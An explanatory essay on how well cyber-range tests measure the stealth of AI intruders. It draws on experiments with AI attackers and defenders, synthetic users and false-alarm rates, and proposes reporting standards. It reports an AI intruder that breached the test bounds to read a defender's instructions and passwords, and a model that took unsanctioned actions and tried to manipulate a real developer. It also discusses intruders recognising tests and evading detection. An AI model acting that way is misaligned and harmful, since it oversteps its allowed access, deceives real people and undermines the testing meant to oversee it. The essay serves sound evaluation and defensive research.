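In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) put an AI defender on two commercial training networks and timed how long it took to notice an AI intruder. One network represented a company, and the other represented a healthcare provider and a government agency. The intruder was always Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that can run on an organization's own computers. The defender started 30 minutes before the attack,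 with passwords for every host and a full description of the network.

| Network | Defender | First detection after the attack began | Hosts taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 2 hours | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | About 20 minutes | 11 of 13 |
| Two organizations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 minutes | 0 of 15 |
| Two organizations | alias2-mini | Never, in 4 hours 39 minutes | 0 of 15 |

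These times to detection range from 20 minutes to never, even though the same model attacked each time with the same general instructions. This suggests that they depend on more than the intruder's stealth. In the last run, the intruder made thousands of password guesses, which is not stealthy, but it escaped detection because the defender was monitoring a different part of the network.

The 20-minute detection is also doubtful. The defender reacted to connections from one subnetwork by blocking them, but the paper's list of defensive actions describes that block as stopping connections from monitoring software. The defender may therefore have raised a false alarm that happened to coincide with a real attack. Lincoln Laboratory's 1999 scoring could also credit such coincidences.

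Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe workstations and user accounts on these networks but no simulated users. In one run the intruder sent 21 phishing emails, which failed, and the researchers cite the lack of user interaction as one reason. The defenders therefore had little ordinary work to mistake for an attack. The researchers told the intruder to be stealthy and blend in with normal traffic, but it was noisy anyway. They conclude that their results probably overestimate how well the defenders would detect a real adversary.

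The finding that this intruder was noisy seems fairly robust. On the second network, Claude Opus 4.6 as defender found 4,157 alerts within 32 minutes, or about 130 a minute. Ordinary office work would have to generate a huge number of similar alerts to hide the intruder's. A finding that an intruder was quiet would need much more support, because how quiet an intruder seems depends on what else is happening on the network and who is watching.

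*Synthetic APTs* (2026) uses a similar setup. Claude Opus 4.6 attacks two ranges in the style of five hacking groups, and an AI defender again gets a 30-minute head start. The paper records what triggered each detection as well as when it happened, which helps a reader judge whether the same trigger would stand out in an office. A language model compiles the timeline from both sides' logs, so someone still has to check it.

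In *StealthBench* (2026), language models read the record of an agent's actions and judge how stealthy the agent was. There is no defender whose detection time could be measured. This method avoids the problem of background traffic, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have set off an alarm. *StealthBench* leaves a comparison with endpoint detection software, which monitors individual computers, to future work.

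### Ten alarms a day

An invented example shows how much harmless activity can matter. An IDS has one rule, which raises an alarm when someone logs in from an address it hasn't seen before. The staff have time to check 10 alarms a day, and an intruder sets off one a day.

On a network where the synthetic users always log in from the same addresses, the intruder causes the only alarm. The staff check it and find the intruder on the first day. On another network, 400 harmless logins a day also come from new addresses. If the staff pick 10 of the 401 alarms at random, their chance of finding the intruder that day is

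10 / 401 ≈ 2.5%

At that rate, discovery takes 40 days on average. The intruder behaved identically on both networks, so the harmless users account for the whole difference. Both networks are plausible. New client addresses soon stopped appearing in the attack-free Lincoln data, while the university server that Mahoney and Chan recorded had well over 400 new ones a day.

A clumsier intruder might set off the same rule 20 times a day. On the quiet network, the staff would find it on the first day, just as they found the careful one. On the busy network, they would have about a 39% chance of finding it each day, compared with 2.5% for the careful intruder. The careful intruder is much stealthier, but the difference shows only on the busy network.

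Random checking is a pessimistic assumption, since staff usually have some idea which alarms are serious. If the IDS scored each alarm and ranked the intruder's among the top 10, staff would find it on the first day even with 400 harmless alarms. They could also dismiss many alarms at once if they knew the shared cause, such as a group of employees at a conference, so the number of separate causes can matter more than the number of alarms.

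*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) uses a measure that includes such a ranking. It sorts alerts from highest to lowest score, with ties ordered by time, and counts the share of attacks found before false positives exceed 10 a day. The rule in the example gives every alarm the same score, so its result would depend mainly on whether the intruder logged in early. Unrealistic users would distort this measure, as they would any other that depends on false alarms, by changing which attacks reach the top of the list.

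### The same attacker with and without users

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this effect on a real range. The experiment used a network of 37 virtual machines on Crate, a range run by the Swedish Defence Research Agency. Synthetic users exchanged emails, opened files and visited internal websites on fixed schedules. A simulated administrator occasionally logged in to other machines and ran commands.

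The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses its actions with machine learning models and handwritten rules rather than a language model. Automated defenders could shut down a host or cut it off from other parts of the network. The synthetic users were active in about half the combinations of settings and switched off in the rest.

The team first ran the network without an attacker or a defender to measure false alerts. Software checked for new alerts every 30 seconds and translated them into "attack steps", such as an attempt to connect to a machine. In each interval, a given attack step had an average 1.7% chance of appearing falsely without users and a 3.3% chance with them. Over a two-hour test, that is about 4 false appearances per attack step without users and 8 with them. About half of the false alerts therefore came from idle machines, where programs such as Windows Defender and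 the mail server triggered them.

The users also changed how much the attacker achieved. The team gave every host a value and added up a cost for each moment that the attacker controlled it:

| Defender | Attacker's setting | Average attack cost without users | With users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rule | Direct route | 931 | 1,479 |
| Trained without noise | Direct route | 816 | 1,435 |
| Trained with noise | Direct route | 1,673 | 1,655 |
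| Handwritten rule | Exploring | 1,344 | 2,050 |
| Trained without noise | Exploring | 918 | 1,815 |
| Trained with noise | Exploring | 3,816 | 3,032 |

Against the first two defenders, the attacker did considerably more damage when users were present. Nyberg and colleagues suggest that the attacker may have gained time while the defenders dealt with false alerts. The defender trained with noise didn't show this pattern, but its results against the exploring attacker varied too much to conclude much from the last row. Each figure comes from roughly eight tests.

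This result supports the argument that background activity can change how successful an intruder appears. It doesn't measure stealth directly, because the costs depend on what the defender did after an alert as well as when it noticed the attacker. The team also didn't compare the false alerts with those on a real network, so it's unknown whether 3.3% is more realistic than 1.7%.

Five people with experience in log analysis did the automated defenders' job with the synthetic users present. They had the lowest overall costs, mainly because they were better at ignoring false alerts. An intruder that survives because an automated defender is busy with synthetic users might therefore not survive against a human.

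Ranges have an advantage here over simulators, which represent a network only as a set of variables. In a simulator, someone has to choose the false alarm rate. Nyberg and colleagues trained their noise-hardened defender in a simulator with a false alarm rate of 1% per attack step, less than a third of the rate they then measured on the range with users. The CAGE challenges, public competitions for software that defends a simulated network, include "green" agents that represent ordinary users. These agents help train a defender to tolerate harmless activity, but they don't operate real mail programs or browsers. A stealth score from such a simulator would mostly reflect the designers' assumptions about what users do and which actions get noticed.

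### Errors in both directions

It would be convenient if unrealistic users always made intruders look too visible, since a tester could then treat the stealth score as a lower limit. But some faults have the opposite effect:

| Fault in the test | Effect on the intruder | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless users are too few or too uniform | Looks too visible | Measured in the 1999 data |
| The attack comes from a distinctive machine | Looks too visible | Measured in the 1999 data |
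| Synthetic users never vary their schedules | Looks too visible | Inference |
| The defender expects an attack within hours | Looks too visible | Inference |
| Accounts have no personal habits | Looks too stealthy | Inference |
| Software that controls the users resembles malware | Looks too stealthy | Inference |
| Nobody reports anything odd | Looks too stealthy | Inference |
| Some hosts have no monitoring | Looks too stealthy | Happened on the Swedish range |

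A distinctive machine caused the time-to-live artifact in the 1999 data, and the same problem could easily recur. In the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the intruder worked from its own machine on a separate subnetwork, so any defender that learned to distrust that subnetwork would look very good at detection.

A defender's expectations could have a similar effect. An AI defender that knows an exercise is under way can safely treat almost anything unusual as an attack. Doing the same in an office where attacks are rare would shut down the network several times a week. On the Swedish range, Nyberg and colleagues chose which alerts counted as attack steps after running the same attacker and users for a week. They acknowledge that this introduced some bias.

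Synthetic users need consistent personal habits to test whether an intruder can use a stolen account unnoticed. Suppose a real accountant opens the same 30 files every month and never works on weekends. An intruder that uses the account to open engineering drawings on a Sunday departs from those habits in both the files it opens and the day it works. If a synthetic accountant opens random files at random times, the same actions look normal. The detector then misses an intruder it might have caught in a real office, and a tester could wrongly credit the intruder with skill.

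Control software can also hide an intruder by accident. A detector that has learned to accept regular check-ins from GHOSTS clients may also accept those from malware, and staff may turn off a rule that raises an alarm at every check-in. On the Swedish range, the simulated administrator ran commands on other machines with tools that attackers also use. Real administrators do this too, so it would give an intruder extra cover only if the simulated one did it more often.

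Employees can also expose an intruder by noticing that a password has stopped working or asking a colleague about a strange email. The synthetic users in these tests don't call the help desk. They also don't fall for tricks unless programmed to, which could push an intruder toward noisier methods. No one on the commercial range could fall for the phishing emails or report them.

On the Swedish range, the attacker's first machine was supposed to have the same monitoring software as the others, but it was left out by accident and nobody noticed until after the tests. As a result, nothing the attacker did on that machine could raise an alarm from its host logs.

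No published test measures all these effects on one intruder, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Whether a range overstates or understates an intruder's stealth overall probably depends on both the range and the intruder's methods.

### Could the intruder recognize the synthetic users?

An AI intruder reads much of what it finds on a network, so it might notice that nobody really works there. The signs could include 50 desktops with identical schedules, mail that makes no sense, or a program that operates the synthetic user, such as the GHOSTS client. The idea that an AI intruder would draw the right conclusion from these signs is an inference, and none of the stealth tests described here is reported to have checked whether it does.

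There is evidence that AI intruders discover the systems used to run a test. When defenders blocked the intruder on the ranges of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, it turned to the platform that hosted the range and to the defender's machine. In one run it read the defender's instructions, including passwords, from a computer the two agents shared. The team then moved the agents to separate machines and told the intruder which systems were off limits. An agent that finds the defender's instructions could presumably also find a synthetic user's timeline.

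An intruder that concludes it is in a test might stop hiding because discovery has no consequences, or it might become more careful if its instructions reward stealth. Either way, the score would measure its behavior in a test, which could differ from its behavior elsewhere. Even an intruder that hasn't concluded it is in a test could benefit from synthetic users that are easy to predict, by treating them as part of the environment.

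Testers can search the intruder's recorded reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, although an absence of remarks doesn't prove that it suspected nothing. They can also give a different model the files and logs the intruder would see, mixed with material from real offices, and ask it to identify the real material. This is similar to the test with human experts, but what a model detects is closer to what the intruder would detect.

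### Does a shared background make rankings fair?

A tester who only wants to know which of two intruders is stealthier may not need an accurate score for either. Both face the same synthetic users and detector, so the range's faults affect both. This argument is reasonable when the intruders use similar methods. If a new version of a model attacks in much the same way as the old one but sets off half as many alarms, it is probably stealthier, even if both counts are higher than they would be on a real network.

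The argument fails when the range can't distinguish a careful intruder from a clumsy one. In the alarm example, staff on the quiet network found both intruders on the first day. On a network where nothing raises an alarm, every intruder gets a perfect score for stealth.

The comparison also fails when an artifact affects one intruder more than the other. Suppose intruder A logs in from new addresses and intruder B works from a desktop inside the office. If the synthetic users on a range never log in from new addresses and have no habits, A is easy to catch and B is hard to catch. In a real office, A's logins might disappear among hundreds of others, while B's unusual choice of files could stand out. Results from the range would then put the two in the wrong order, even though both faced identical conditions.

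*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* shows that a ranking of models can change from one network to another, though its results concern defenders. On the company network, alias2-mini detected the intruder much sooner than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but on the other network it detected nothing, while Claude Opus 4.6 took 32 minutes. Each combination was run only once, so some of this may be chance, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues write that such comparisons need statistics from repeated runs.

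A stealth ranking is more believable if it stays the same when the background changes. A tester could repeat the comparison with more new addresses, different schedules, and the attack coming from a machine that synthetic users also use. If intruder A remains stealthier in all these versions, the ranking probably doesn't depend on any of those features, though it could still depend on something the tester didn't vary.

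### What a credible score would report

A claim such as "the intruder avoided detection for six hours" leaves out most of what a reader needs to judge it. A credible stealth score would come with the following:

- **The detector and its operators.** This includes the rules, the alarm threshold, the number of alarms they can check each day, and what they know about the exercise.
- **False alarms without an attack.** The tester should run the synthetic users alone, count the alarms by cause, and compare them with those from a real network if possible.
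- **Separate times** for the first alarm, the first alarm that a defender recognized as an attack, and the moment the defender stopped the intruder.
- **The trigger for each discovery,** so that readers can check whether it was a simulation artifact.
- **What the intruder achieved before discovery.** An intruder that does nothing is perfectly stealthy.
- **Results with and without synthetic users,** and with suspicious features such as distinctive addresses removed.
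- **The number of runs and how they varied,** including those in which nobody found the intruder.

A stealth score needs separate times for the first alert and for the defender's discovery of the attack. If the clock stops at the first alert, the attack counts as discovered even if the defender dismissed every alert. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* distinguishes between an alert on a real attack that a language model wrongly closes and a detected attack that ends up with no open alert. An attack may have several alerts, so closing one doesn't necessarily hide it.

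A run that ends after five hours without discovery shows only that discovery would take more than five hours, and leaving it out would make the average time to discovery too short. A small number of runs is also weak evidence of stealth. If an intruder escapes detection in all of 10 independent runs, its true chance of being detected in a run could still be as high as 26%, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

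A stealth test needs to report what the intruder achieved, because a broken intruder would look very stealthy if the test counted only alarms. In Sweden, this kind of failure went unnoticed for several rounds. A fault kept Lore from attacking properly, and the team thought the defenders were blocking it. They discovered the mistake when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. After that, they began each day with a run without a defender to confirm that the attacker still worked.

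Comparing an AI intruder's stealth with that of human intruders on the same range is much more informative than measuring it alone. The humans should have the same goal, starting access, tools and stealth instructions as the AI, and face the same synthetic users and defenders. Suppose defenders find the AI after a median of 40 minutes and experienced human testers after 45. The AI is then about as visible as the testers on that range. If the same testers usually stay hidden for days when companies hire them to test real networks, the range probably makes intruders too visible.

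Humans and AI systems also work at different speeds, so the score should include alarms per completed step as well as alarms per hour. Suppose an AI intruder completes an attack in one hour and sets off 30 alarms, while a person takes 10 hours to complete the same attack and sets off 60. The AI sets off 30 alarms per hour and the person only 6, but the AI sets off half as many alarms in total and gives the defenders less time to respond.

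Comparisons of this kind exist for success at hacking but are harder to find for stealth. Sperisen and colleagues had results from people and AI agents on the same challenges, but those challenges did not involve detection. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite ARTEMIS, a system of cooperating AI agents that outperformed 9 of 10 human participants in testing the security of a university network with 8,000 hosts. A comparison on a working network has real background traffic, so its organizers could avoid most of the problems with synthetic users if they also counted alarms and recorded how long discovery took. But they would face the privacy and safety concerns that led Lincoln Laboratory to simulate a base.

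As another control, the tester could give a person an account on the range and some ordinary office work, without telling the defenders. If the defenders report this person as quickly as the AI intruder, they are detecting anyone who doesn't behave like a synthetic user.

### Intrusions outside the test

Incidents on real networks can be used to roughly check detection times measured on a range. If defenders on a range usually find AI intruders in half an hour, but similar intruders remain on company networks for days, the range's results are suspect. *Introducing SOLVE+*, in which the AI evaluation company Irregular proposes a way to score whole attacks, mentions a recent swarm of autonomous agents that kept up an intrusion for several days. That duration isn't the time to discovery, because defenders may notice an intruder long before they remove it.

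In July 2026, an AISI test reached beyond the range. AISI was comparing an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to manipulate a real developer. The investigators were examining tests they had set up themselves, so how quickly they found these actions would be weak evidence of how quickly a company would notice an unknown intruder.

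Even good records of real incidents would be a biased sample, because they omit undiscovered intrusions. The networks, defenders and intruders' goals also differ from case to case, and public accounts rarely give the number of false alarms the staff were handling at the time. Real incidents can show that a stealth score is badly wrong, but they can't replace testing the same intruder against the same detector with different background activity.
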